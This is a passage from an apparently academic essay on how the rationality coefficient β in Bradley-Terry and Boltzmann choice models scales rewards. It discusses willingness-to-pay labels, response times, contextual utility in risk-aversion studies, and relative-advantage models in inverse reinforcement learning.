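Juechems and colleagues kept the range of prizes the same, so their results support limited precision but do not show whether errors grow with the range. If errors do grow this way, a β estimated from everyday trips would be too high for decisions with much larger stakes. Ghosal and colleagues warn against this kind of overestimate.

### Spelling errors and dangerous medical advice

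*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a counterexample to the claim that all kinds of choice share one β. In one pair of language model answers, the only difference is that one has an obvious spelling error. In another pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in each pair, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

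Suppose people pick the better answer 99% of the time, both when the worse answer contains a spelling error and when it gives bad medical advice. The reward difference in each case is then 4.6/β. If people would give up a thousand times as much to avoid the bad advice as to avoid the spelling error, β must be a thousand times smaller for medical advice. If β were the same for both, the chance of picking the bad advice would be about exp(−4,600), and one careless click would be enough to refute the hypothesis that the bad advice is a thousand times worse.

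The model can even estimate a larger reward difference for a minor error than for a dangerous one. Most people can spot a misspelled word, but people without medical training may not recognize dangerous advice. If they identify the better medical answer only 70% of the time, the estimated reward difference is 0.85/β, less than a fifth of the difference for spelling.

Besides this thought experiment, Whitfill and Slocum also collected data. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one language model answer with another, and gathered more than 25,000 such judgments. The labelers reported that stating an amount took only about 6–10% longer than picking the better answer. In one example with a high value, 6.34, a full explanation of data structures replaced what looks like a spreadsheet error message. In another, with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear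 family" adequately, but one was more formal and informative.

They then trained one model on the labelers' preferred answers, using direct preference optimization, and another on the stated amounts. On pairs that neither model had seen, they compared the reward differences implied by each model with the labelers' stated amounts. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. They argue that the two models should have done about equally well if the Bradley–Terry formula had captured the strength of preferences.

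The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because the test favours the model trained on amounts. That model was trained on the same kind of data as the test used, to minimize the same squared error. The other model was trained without amounts, so its rewards need not be in the same unit. If it had got every relative size right but predicted twice the stated amounts, its squared error would have been as large as if it had predicted no difference for any pair. A fairer test would rescale each model's predictions to fit the amounts as closely as possible before comparing their errors.

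The labelers stated what they would pay but didn't pay it, so they may have exaggerated. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes any exaggeration that is the same for all questions. It wouldn't remove a tendency to exaggerate more about health than about spelling, which would distort the ratio they want to measure. The study also had only five labelers, so the results may not hold for other people.

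Whitfill and Slocum also find that the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, and count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This argument seems mistaken, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for a person's errors in judging one pair. It allows the true reward differences to have any distribution across pairs.

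Another of their experiments provides better evidence because it doesn't use the amounts as the standard of success. Labelers compared pairs of language models whose answers differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they picked the better answer and stated an amount. They then said which model they preferred overall. In 90% of the 401 comparisons, a method based on the amounts selected a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other one. A method based only on the preferred answers did so in 83%. The two methods selected different models in 48 comparisons. The reported percentages imply that the labeler preferred the model selected using the amounts in 32 of these, preferred the other model in 4, and was indifferent in 12.

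The amounts therefore contain information about importance that a single choice does not. However, the method based on preferred answers had only the winner for each prompt, not how often the labeler would pick it in repeated comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether those rates would have been as informative as the amounts.

Their theorem has a similar limitation. Suppose two people prefer the same answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. If neither ever makes a mistake, no algorithm can tell them apart by their choices. If they do make mistakes, their error rates could reveal the difference, but recovering the right weights from those rates would require knowing that β is the same for every prompt, which is the assumption in question.

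Whitfill and Slocum also trained chatbots on the two kinds of data. When the answers differed mainly in style, the chatbot trained on preferred answers produced the better answer 67% of the time, against 56% for the one trained on amounts. When they differed in substance, the chatbot trained on amounts did better, at 47% against 45%. That advantage is small, and another language model was used to classify which differences were substantial. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if training on choices alone gives too much weight to differences that are easy to see.

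None of these results measures β directly for two kinds of choice. To do that, researchers would need to have the same people repeatedly compare answers about spelling and about medical advice, and record how often they pick the better answer and how much real money they would pay for it. Then they could check whether a dollar's worth of improvement raises the log-odds of picking the better answer equally in both. Enke and colleagues used real money, and the same hundredfold increase in pay improved answers to the bat-and-ball task but had no clear effect on the other five tasks. A significant result in one task and none in the others doesn't prove that the tasks differ, but it doesn't support a shared β either.

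## Estimating the rationality coefficient and finding other measures of strength

If β can differ between kinds of choice, a modeller would do better to measure it than to set it to 1 everywhere. β and the reward enter the likelihood only as a product, so the modeller can't measure β from choices about a person's own values and needs a task whose rewards are known in advance.

### Calibration with a known reward

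Ghosal and colleagues estimate the rationality coefficient β by showing a person a reward function, for example a number of points for each colour of tile on a map, and asking for choices that would earn many points. β is then the only unknown, and the modeller picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable. If two routes differ by one point and the person picks the better one 80% of the time, the estimate of β is ln 4, or about 1.39 per point.

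The first test used simulated people moving around a 10-by-10 map with four colours. The simulated person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop a robot partway along its route. The system estimated β from five pieces of feedback under each of four known reward functions. It then received five more under an unknown reward function and acted on the posterior mean of 1,000 reward hypotheses. The average error in β was between 0.048 and 0.06, depending on the kind of feedback. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the system did much better with the estimated β than with β = 1, and about as well as with the true value.

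Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the hypotheses "comfort" and "safety" start out equally probable. "Comfort" gives the smooth route 1 more reward than the other route, and "safety" does the reverse. The passenger cares about safety but takes the smooth route once by mistake. The probability of "safety" falls to 38% if the system assumes β = 0.5, to 27% if it assumes β = 1, and to 0.7% if it assumes β = 5. A system that underestimates β learns slowly from good choices but recovers easily from bad ones. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise modellers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side.

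This advice depends on the experiment's setup. Every reward hypothesis was a vector of four numbers with length 1, so no hypothesis could imply much larger stakes than another. When hypotheses differ in scale, setting β too low also weakens the penalty for large stakes. For the passenger who had made one trip, on the smooth route, no safety advantage s makes the system take the safe route when β is 1, but any s between about 1.1 and 44 does when β is 0.1.

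The simulations show signs of this problem. When the system underestimated β, it still chose good routes but estimated the rewards less accurately. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by noting that adding a constant to the rewards can leave behaviour unchanged. Averaging probably contributes too, because a low β leaves many hypotheses with similar probabilities, and the mean of several lists that each have length 1 but point in different directions is shorter than 1.

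### Biased people and real people

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, whom no value of β describes exactly. These biases included myopia, which gives too little weight to later rewards, and a tendency to attend mainly to the most intense moment of a route. For a person with both, the system lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour when it assumed β = 1, and 11% when it estimated β. A system that knew the exact biases lost 5%.

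Estimating β didn't help when the person had an optimism bias, which makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are. The best-fitting β varied considerably with the reward function for an optimistic person, but hardly varied for a myopic one. A single β for all reward functions therefore fails for the optimist, even though their bias is the same under each one. If the passenger is an optimist, a β that fits them if they love comfort may be wrong if they love safety.

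In a study on the same kind of map, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Demonstrating was hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept going in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from four of a person's reward functions and tested it on the fifth. The estimate improved on β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not significantly for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values may overstate the evidence.

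In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when people were fairly consistent. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both. A demonstration can be more informative because the person picks one route out of all possible routes, but a person who errs a lot can end up on one of the many routes that give little information about their reward. A well-chosen comparison leaves those routes out.

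The study shows that β depends on how people give feedback, but it doesn't solve the passenger's problem. A calibrated β is measured per assigned point, so to apply it to comfort and safety, the modeller must assume that one unit of the passenger's own reward makes them as consistent as one assigned point does. This was true by construction in the simulations, because the known and unknown reward functions all had length 1. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the more basic difficulty that a modeller can't always "incept" a reward function into someone's head.

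### Treating β as unknown

Without a calibration task, a modeller can give β a prior and average over it. Write L(βR) for the Boltzmann likelihood of the record when β multiplies all the rewards in R. The averaged likelihood of the hypothesis is

L̄(R) = ∫ L(βR) p(β) dβ

where p(β) is the prior. A modeller who has no idea even of the order of magnitude of β might choose p(β) = 1/β, which gives the range from 0.1 to 1 the same weight as the range from 1 to 10. Now multiply all the rewards by k and substitute u = kβ. Since dβ/β equals du/u,

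L̄(kR) = ∫ L(kβR) dβ/β = ∫ L(uR) du/u = L̄(R)

The scale of a reward hypothesis no longer affects its likelihood. A safety advantage of 1,000 fits any record of the passenger's choices as well as an advantage of 1, because a proportionally smaller β always explains the mistakes. The hypotheses no longer share a common unit, and mistakes don't count more heavily against those with large stakes.

Both sides of this equation are infinite. As β approaches zero, every choice between two options becomes a coin toss, so the likelihood of n choices approaches (1/2)ⁿ instead of zero. The integral therefore diverges near zero, because the area under 1/β there is infinite. If no recorded choice goes against the reward hypothesis, the integral also diverges at large β. The modeller must therefore cut the prior off at some smallest β, which again sets a unit for reward, though only weakly.

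The table shows the effect for the passenger who took the safe route on eight of ten trips, where the safe route is better by k. The prior is 1/β for all β above 0.01. All values are relative to k = 1.

| k | Likelihood, β = 1 | Averaged likelihood | k × averaged likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁶⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

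Up to about k = 100, averaging over β removes almost all of the penalty, so larger stakes count for more in the posterior mean. Beyond that, the two mistakes are improbable even at the smallest permitted β, and the exponential penalty returns. The cut-off on β thus acts as a maximum for the rewards, and lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 would allow stakes ten times larger.

Priors that need no cut-off can have a similar effect. Suppose the prior for β is exponential, so its density is finite and positive at zero. If the record contains at least one contrary choice, the averaged likelihood falls only as 1/k for large k. The contribution to the posterior mean is k times this likelihood, so it levels off. Further contrary choices don't make the decline steeper, because a small enough β accounts for many mistakes as readily as for a few. The penalty on large k stays exponential only if the prior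 excludes values of β near zero or makes them extremely improbable.

Ghosal and colleagues mention, but did not try, estimating β from choices when the reward is unknown, by averaging over the reward hypotheses. The estimate would depend on the prior for the size of the rewards, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the rewards.

### Coefficients that vary

Later work has mostly let β vary. Some methods give each teacher a separate coefficient, and if the teachers share one reward function, these coefficients can be determined up to a common scale factor. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β depend on the situation, so that a driver might be consistent on an empty road and erratic at a crowded junction. It weights each state's reward by that state's β and models both as weighted sums of the same features.

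In this model, data from one person don't determine which set of weights describes the reward and which describes the rationality. Lerner proposes to separate them by assuming that several people want the same thing but differ in where they make mistakes. This depends on the assumption of weighted sums, because if β could be any function of the state, doubling the reward of a junction and halving everyone's β there wouldn't change any prediction. The evidence so far is preliminary. The method recovered the weights of simulated agents that followed the model exactly, but Lerner didn't complete the planned experiments with human data.

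The same problem arises with prompts in language-model training. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give every prompt y its own noise scale q(y), so β in the Bradley–Terry model becomes 1/q(y). They point out that choices then reveal only the reward gap divided by q(y). Choice rates therefore no longer show whether a question about medicine involves larger stakes than one about spelling, as they would with a single β for all prompts.

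Khorasani and colleagues try to recover the lost information from ratings of how strongly people prefer one answer to another. They convert each rating into a margin, a fixed number of reward units, and work with a score for each comparison:

score = (reward gap − margin) / q(y)

The paper proves that known scores for a prompt determine q(y) and the reward gaps if and only if there is no way to assign one number to each answer so that every margin equals the difference between two answers' numbers.

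This condition means that the ratings determine the noise scale q(y) only when the margins can't be written as differences between numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Assigning the answers the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduces these margins, so q(y) could be anything. If the last margin is 3 instead, no such numbers exist. The reward gap between A and C must still equal the sum of the other two gaps, so adding the scores for A over B and B over C and subtracting the score for A over C cancels the rewards and leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/q(y), or 1/q(y).

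In practice, nobody observes the scores, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They limit its output to between 0.5 and 2, so β can differ between prompts by at most a factor of four, far less than the factor of a thousand needed in the earlier comparison between a spelling error and dangerous medical advice.

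A version of their method that also corrects for answer length beat ordinary direct preference optimization in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on another, as judged by a reward model. This suggests that the combined method is useful, but it doesn't show that the fitted scale measures human noise. They caution that the scale may reflect unclear prompts or errors in their own models. The margins also depend on a convention, because each step on the rating scale counts by default as one unit of reward for every prompt.

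### Why behaviour can't settle the question

Changing β is only one way to explain a person's mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) allows any explanation. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. The task is to infer the reward function and planner from complete knowledge of the person's behaviour.

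Their first theorem states that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Suppose a passenger always takes the safe route. They may value safety and choose well, value danger and always choose the option they like least, or value nothing and act from habit. Watching them in more cities doesn't help, because all three explanations can predict the same behaviour everywhere.

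Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward function and its planner. Any pair that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The habit explanation comes close to this minimum, because it adds only a reward of zero and an instruction to repeat the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from the ways they go wrong.

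Simplicity also fails to rule out the opposite of the true reward function. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner reverse them back, makes the program only slightly longer. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which a short program can express simple operations such as changing a sign.

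The Boltzmann model avoids these results because modellers assume the sign of the rationality coefficient β instead of inferring it. A β of −1 with rewards −R predicts the same choices as a β of 1 with rewards R, and requiring β to be non-negative rules out the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't establish them. Requiring β to be equal under the "comfort" and "safety" hypotheses is another such assumption, though it concerns the scale of the rewards rather than their sign.

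### What response times add

Recording how long a person takes to choose gives the modeller more behaviour to explain, and a more detailed model of the planner to explain it with. The usual choice is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a decision as a race between two barriers:

1. The passenger spends a short, fixed time reading the two options.
2. Evidence then starts at zero and changes at random from moment to moment. On average it moves towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in reward.
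3. When the evidence reaches +a, the passenger takes one route, and when it reaches −a, they take the other.

The barrier a represents caution. A careful passenger has a high barrier, which makes them slower and more accurate. The random movement has a variance of 1 per second. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the resulting formulas, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

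P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. The second combines a and v differently, so using both formulas makes it possible to estimate a and v separately. Suppose a passenger takes the safe route 88% of the time. With v = 1 and a = 1, they take 0.76 seconds on average to decide after reading the options. With v = 0.5 and a = 2, they choose the safe route just as often but take about 3 seconds.

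Times also remain informative when choices don't. With a = 1, the model predicts:

| Reward difference v | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 s |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 0.10 s |

A handful of timed choices would distinguish the last two rows, which nobody could tell apart by counting mistakes. By the formulas of Li and colleagues, estimating a difference of 5 takes about 1,100 times as many answers from choices alone as from choices and response times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the modeller uses only choices, but only in proportion to their size when response times are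 included.

This changes the penalty for large stakes. For a passenger who makes n₊ agreeing and n₋ contrary choices and spends T seconds deciding in total, the likelihood of v is proportional to

exp(av(n₊ − n₋) − v²T/2)

The second term grows with the square of v, even when the record contains no mistakes. With a = 1, ten agreeing choices that take 7.6 seconds in total fit best at v = 1.3, and the likelihood at v = 10 is lower by a factor of about 10¹²⁴. If only the choices were counted, v = 10 would fit better than v = 1.3. Slow answers can therefore limit the estimated stakes when all the choices agree, which only the prior could do when the model used choices alone.

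The formula is also very sensitive to distraction. If the passenger's phone rings and one choice takes 60 seconds, that choice alone favours indifference over v = 5 by a factor of more than 10³²³. The pause distorts the estimate much as a careless answer does in the plain Bradley–Terry model. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention may vary too much for their response times to be reliable.

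Response times don't determine the unit of reward either. Multiplying the drift, the barrier and the size of the random movement by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times, so setting the variance to 1 fixes the unit by convention. With response times, the modeller no longer has to assume that the passenger is equally cautious under "comfort" and "safety", but must still assume that the evidence is equally noisy under both.

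### Tests with simulated and human times

Economists have used response times to infer preferences from noisy choices since at least 2021 (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, cited in Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*). To speed up learning, Li and colleagues divide the average choice, coded as 1 or −1, by the average decision time, which gives v/a. This ratio is enough to rank one person's options, but not to compare people with different barriers. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets, simulated further answers from each fitted model, and tried to find each participant's favourite option within a time limit. Using times as well as choices consistently reduced the number of errors. The simulated answers followed the model by design, so the experiment shows how useful times are if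 the model is right.

Echenique and colleagues study groups of anonymous people with different preferences. Suppose 70% of passengers prefer the smooth route by 0.5 and 30% prefer the safe route by 3, all with a = 1. Passengers choose the smooth route about 51% of the time, but the safe route's average reward is 0.55 higher. An observer can't tell this from choices alone but can with decision times, because the passengers who prefer the safe route decide almost three times as fast.

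Their method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on its time, and the average of the results estimates the average reward difference. The weights depend on the barrier, which they estimate from the quickest answers. Over very short times, random movement matters much more than drift, so the rarity of quick answers shows how far away the barrier is. In symbols, a is the limit of

−ln E[exp(−λT)] / √(2λ)

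as λ grows, where T is here the time of a single decision and E is the average over decisions. They prove that the estimated average approaches the true one as the data grow, even if each person answers only once.

The proof requires everyone to have the same barrier. Echenique and colleagues describe this as equivalent to a common temperature in the Bradley–Terry model, that is, a shared β. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. The estimated weights for money and delay pointed within about 4 degrees of the target direction, compared with about 6.5 degrees for a method that used only choices. Both results are good, but the test compared only the direction of the weights, not their size. The target direction itself came from each participant's choices, without their response times.

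*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that, among one person's answers, a quicker one usually indicates a stronger preference. It ranks each person's comparisons by speed and trains a reward model to give the quicker ones larger reward differences. With simulated response times, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy.

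Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged answers from language models, with four judgments per comparison. Ranking by response time didn't improve the reward model. They suspect that the times were misleading because the workers also had to rate and justify their preferences. Ranking by agreement among the four workers worked better, and raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement is itself a kind of choice rate, so high agreement can also mean that a difference is important or just obvious.

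### Importance or ease

The drift-diffusion model equates the rate at which evidence accumulates with the difference in reward. Psychologists also use the model for perceptual judgments, such as whether a pattern of dots is moving left or right, where the rate reflects how easy the difference is to see. When people choose between two answers from a language model, the rate depends on both the difference in reward and how easy it is to see. Suppose people pick the better answer 99% of the time in two comparisons. In one, the worse answer contains a typing error, and they decide in one second. In the other, the worse answer gives dangerous medical advice, and they take ten seconds to work that out. Fitting the model to each comparison separately gives a reward difference of 1.5 for the typing error and 0.47 for the medical advice, so the typing error appears to matter about three times as much.

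The Bradley–Terry model with a shared β would at least have rated the two equally. A modeller could avoid the reversal by requiring the same barrier for both comparisons, but the model would then predict equal decision times from equal choice rates, when one comparison actually took ten times as long.

Higher stakes can even slow people down. Echenique and colleagues describe one interpretation of the drift-diffusion model in which a person learns about the options while deliberating and stops when further delay isn't worthwhile. If the stakes rise tenfold but waiting becomes no more unpleasant, it makes sense to deliberate longer. The Nairobi students offered the larger bonus did spend longer on their reasoning problems. A modeller who took speed as a sign of high stakes would have expected the opposite.

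None of these response-time experiments varies how much a choice matters while keeping its difficulty the same. Until one does, a quick answer is better evidence that the passenger could easily tell the routes apart than that they cared a lot about which one they took. Asking what they would pay for the better route measures directly how much the choice matters to them, though the answer is only as reliable as their understanding of the danger.

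## Noise models that rescale each hypothesis before adding error

A modeller can learn more about how much a choice matters from payments and response times, but neither shows that a person's errors would be equally large under rival hypotheses. The modeller can instead assume that errors grow in proportion to each hypothesis's range of rewards, and so divide each hypothesis's rewards by that range before adding error. Economists arrived at this idea while measuring risk aversion, where a shared β leads to clearly wrong predictions.

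### How greater risk aversion comes to predict less caution

Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with this family of utility functions:

u(x) = x¹⁻ʳ / (1 − r), or u(x) = ln x when r = 1

Here x is a sum of money and r is the degree of risk aversion. At r = 0, utility is proportional to money, so the person cares only about a gamble's average payout. When r is above 0, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Each value of r is a separate reward hypothesis because it assigns its own set of utilities to the outcomes.

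Suppose someone can have $50 for certain or toss a coin for either $100 or $10. The gamble pays $55 on average, so a person with r = 0 prefers it. A person with r of about 0.22 is indifferent, and anyone more risk-averse prefers the sure $50. We would therefore expect people to take the $50 more often as r rises. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts something else:

| r | Utility of the sure $50 minus utility of the gamble | Takes the sure $50, sums in dollars | Takes the sure $50, sums in cents |
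|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | practically never |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 73% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.035 | 51% | 50.01% |

Above r = 0.5, greater risk aversion makes the model predict less caution because the scale of the utility formula is arbitrary. An extra dollar adds x⁻ʳ to utility, so at $1 it adds 1 under every hypothesis. At $50, it still adds 1 if r = 0, but only 0.02 if r = 1 and 0.0004 if r = 2. The utility gap between the options shrinks accordingly, while the errors stay the same size. If we write the sums in cents, the hypotheses match at one cent instead, and the predictions change even though the preferences are the same.

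Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this problem is general. They call a model monotone if a higher r always makes the riskier option less likely to be chosen. They prove that the standard model fails this test for every pair of gambles in which people with low r prefer the riskier option and people with high r prefer the safer one. For sums above $1, all the utilities in the formula approach zero as r grows, and so does the gap between any two options. Any lead the safer option gains must therefore eventually shrink. The proof works for any independent errors with the same distribution for every option and every r, so it doesn't depend on the logistic shape.

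This makes r hard to estimate in two ways. First, if someone takes the sure $50 61% of the time, r = 0.28 and r = 1 fit equally well. Second, because the predicted rate never exceeds 73%, someone who takes the $50 every time gets an estimate of about 0.5, however risk-averse they are. That estimate falls to about 0.34 if we count in cents, and it approaches 0.22, the point of indifference, as the numbers grow further.

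Apesteguia and Ballester also looked at 7,928 choices between gambles by 253 Danish adults, from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues. They first estimated β for the whole group, then held it fixed and estimated r for the most cautious fifth, which gave 0.71, barely above the 0.66 for the whole group. When they let β vary as well, r for the cautious fifth rose to 1.47, and β rose from 0.275 to about 129. The standard error of that second β is nearly as large as the estimate, but using a shared β clearly hid most of the difference between these people and the rest.

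They recommend putting the error into r instead of into the utilities. In this random parameter model, a person's risk aversion varies from one choice to the next, and they always pick the option that is better at that moment. If the variation is logistic, then

P(sure $50) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(r − 0.22)))

where λ measures how little r varies. This probability always rises with r. The scale of the utilities has no effect on it, because only the ranking at each value of r matters. For the whole Danish group, this model gave an r of 0.75 instead of 0.66, and for the most cautious fifth 1.87. Apesteguia and Ballester describe the lower figures as biased, but nobody knows the true values, so the comparison shows that the error model matters without showing which one is right. The random parameter model also implies that nobody ever picks an option that is worse at every r. To allow for such choices,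 they add a small probability of a slip, much like a lapse rate.

### Contextual utility

The formula may match the hypotheses at the wrong sum of money. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, considers this possibility before proposing a different model. He used an experiment by the economist John Hey in which 53 people each made 500 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to £150. Wilcox estimated r and β separately for each person and found that the logarithm of β rose almost linearly with r. We would expect this pattern if everyone had the same β and an extra pound at about £69 had the same utility for everyone. Some of the pattern may come from the estimation, since a high estimate of r shrinks the utilities and so requires a high β to fit the same choices.

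Matching the hypotheses at £69 makes the more risk-averse people more cautious in the relevant choices from that experiment. But it fails for lotteries over £100, £150 and £200, where the gaps shrink again when r is high. The same happens with any other matching point once the prizes are large enough. Since multiplying each hypothesis by one fixed number can't solve the problem for every question, the number has to depend on the options.

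In Wilcox's solution, contextual utility, the modeller divides the gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes that either option could produce:

P(safer option) = F(λ × [U(safer) − U(riskier)] / [u(best) − u(worst)])

U is expected utility, F is the S-shaped curve of the error model, and λ takes the place of β. Multiplying all the utilities by k multiplies both the gap and the range by k, so the probability stays the same. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change it either. Wilcox took the idea from experiments in which people confused particular tones more often when the full set covered a wider range.

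For the coin toss, the rescaled gap simplifies to

[u(50) − u(10)] / [u(100) − u(10)] − 1/2

The fraction gives the position of $50 on the person's own scale from $10 to $100. The person would be indifferent between a sure $50 and a gamble that pays $100 with this probability and $10 otherwise, so the fraction doesn't depend on any arbitrary unit. John Pratt proved in 1964 that this fraction is higher for people who are more risk-averse. The table uses the logistic curve with λ = 10.

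| r | Utility range from $10 to $100 | Gap divided by range | Takes the sure $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | −0.06 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 0.07 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 98% |

The probability of the cautious choice now rises with r, as it should, but it doesn't reach 100% because the rescaled gap can't exceed 0.5 in this example. With λ = 10, even an extremely risk-averse person would take the gamble about once in 150 choices.

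Wilcox tested contextual utility on data from 80 people who had chosen between lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. He fitted several error models to choices that included the £0 prize, then used them to predict choices among £10, £20 and £30. This was a demanding test because people had made the safer choice 76% of the time in the first set but only 38% in the second. Contextual utility predicted the new choices significantly better than a model with errors of constant size, and better than one with random preferences. When Wilcox fitted the models to both sets together, contextual utility again did best, though its lead over these two models was not clearly significant.

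The result suggests that a person's errors grow with the range of the prizes, at least in this dataset. But it can't show how large that person's errors would have been with different values, so dividing by the range under each hypothesis is as untestable as a shared β.

The method also doesn't guarantee sensible predictions when gambles have more outcomes. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with five. One gamble pays $50 with probability 90%, and $0 or $100 with probability 5% each. The other pays $10 or $90 with probability 40% each, and $0 or $100 with probability 10% each. Both average $50, but the second is riskier. The rescaled advantage of the safer gamble falls from 0.093 at r = 0.7 to 0.076 at r = 0.9, so the more risk-averse person is again less likely to choose it.

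They also consider measuring each option by its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person would find equally good. For the coin toss, this is $55 at r = 0, $43 at r = 0.5, $32 at r = 1 and $18 at r = 2. Subtracting these from the sure $50 gives −$5, $7, $18 and $32, so the sure option's advantage also rises with r. Unlike contextual utility, this method still predicts fewer mistakes when all the sums are larger, because it measures every option in dollars. It therefore assumes that the person's errors are worth the same number of dollars under every hypothesis. The method works whenever one option is a sure sum, but it can fail when both are gambles. If both gambles have the same worst outcome, their certainty equivalents approach that outcome as r grows, and the difference between them shrinks toward zero.

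### Relative advantages in inverse reinforcement learning

Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, raise a similar objection to the Boltzmann model. They want to divide an expert's behaviour into stretches, each aimed at a different subgoal. Each candidate subgoal has a reward of C at one location and zero everywhere else. Under the Boltzmann model, a larger C implies that the expert will choose more accurately, even though the difficulty of the task and the best route are unchanged. A modeller would have to readjust β to compensate, but the model gives no reference level for setting it.

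Adding a constant reward to every location raises the long-run value of every action by the same amount, so the constant cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. Šošić and colleagues therefore seem mistaken when they say that it causes the same problem as changing the reward's scale.

The scale can differ between hypotheses even when C is the same. Suppose C is 10, the expert collects it once on arrival, and each step of delay reduces its value by 10%. A wrong turn that adds two steps reduces the expected reward from 8.1 to 6.6 if the goal is two steps away, and from 1.22 to 0.98 if it is 20 steps away. With β = 1, the expert takes the correct turn 82% of the time when the goal is near and 56% of the time when it is far. A series of correct turns is then evidence for a nearby goal, because the model assigns correct turns a higher probability when the goal is near.

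Šošić and colleagues found distortions of this kind in a grid world. They used the Boltzmann model to infer an expert's goal from a short path leading straight up the grid. The model assigned high probability to locations near the end of the path, but also to the upper corners and edges, though the path gave no particular evidence for them. An agent that bumps into the edge of the grid tends to stay near it, so a goal there brings more total reward.

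Their alternative measures each action relative to the best and worst actions available in the same state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The relative advantage of the action is

A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − min Q(s, ·)] / [max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·)]

where the minimum and maximum run over all the actions in that state. The best action always gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If all the actions are equally good, they all get the same arbitrary constant. The expert then chooses with probability

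P(a | s) ∝ exp(β A(s, a))

The scale has no effect because A(s, a) stays the same when the reward R is replaced by kR + b, with k positive. Every Q(s, a) becomes k Q(s, a) + b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, but the subtractions remove b/(1 − γ) and the division removes k. In every state and under every hypothesis, the best action is exp(β) times as probable as the worst. In the grid world, this model put less weight on the corners and allowed for goals much further along the expert's path.

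Because the rescaling happens separately in each state, it removes differences in stakes between choices under the same hypothesis, as well as differences in scale between hypotheses. With only two actions, the probability of choosing the worse one is always 1/(1 + exp(β)). At β = ln 9, this is the flat error rate of one in ten that the Boltzmann model was meant to avoid.

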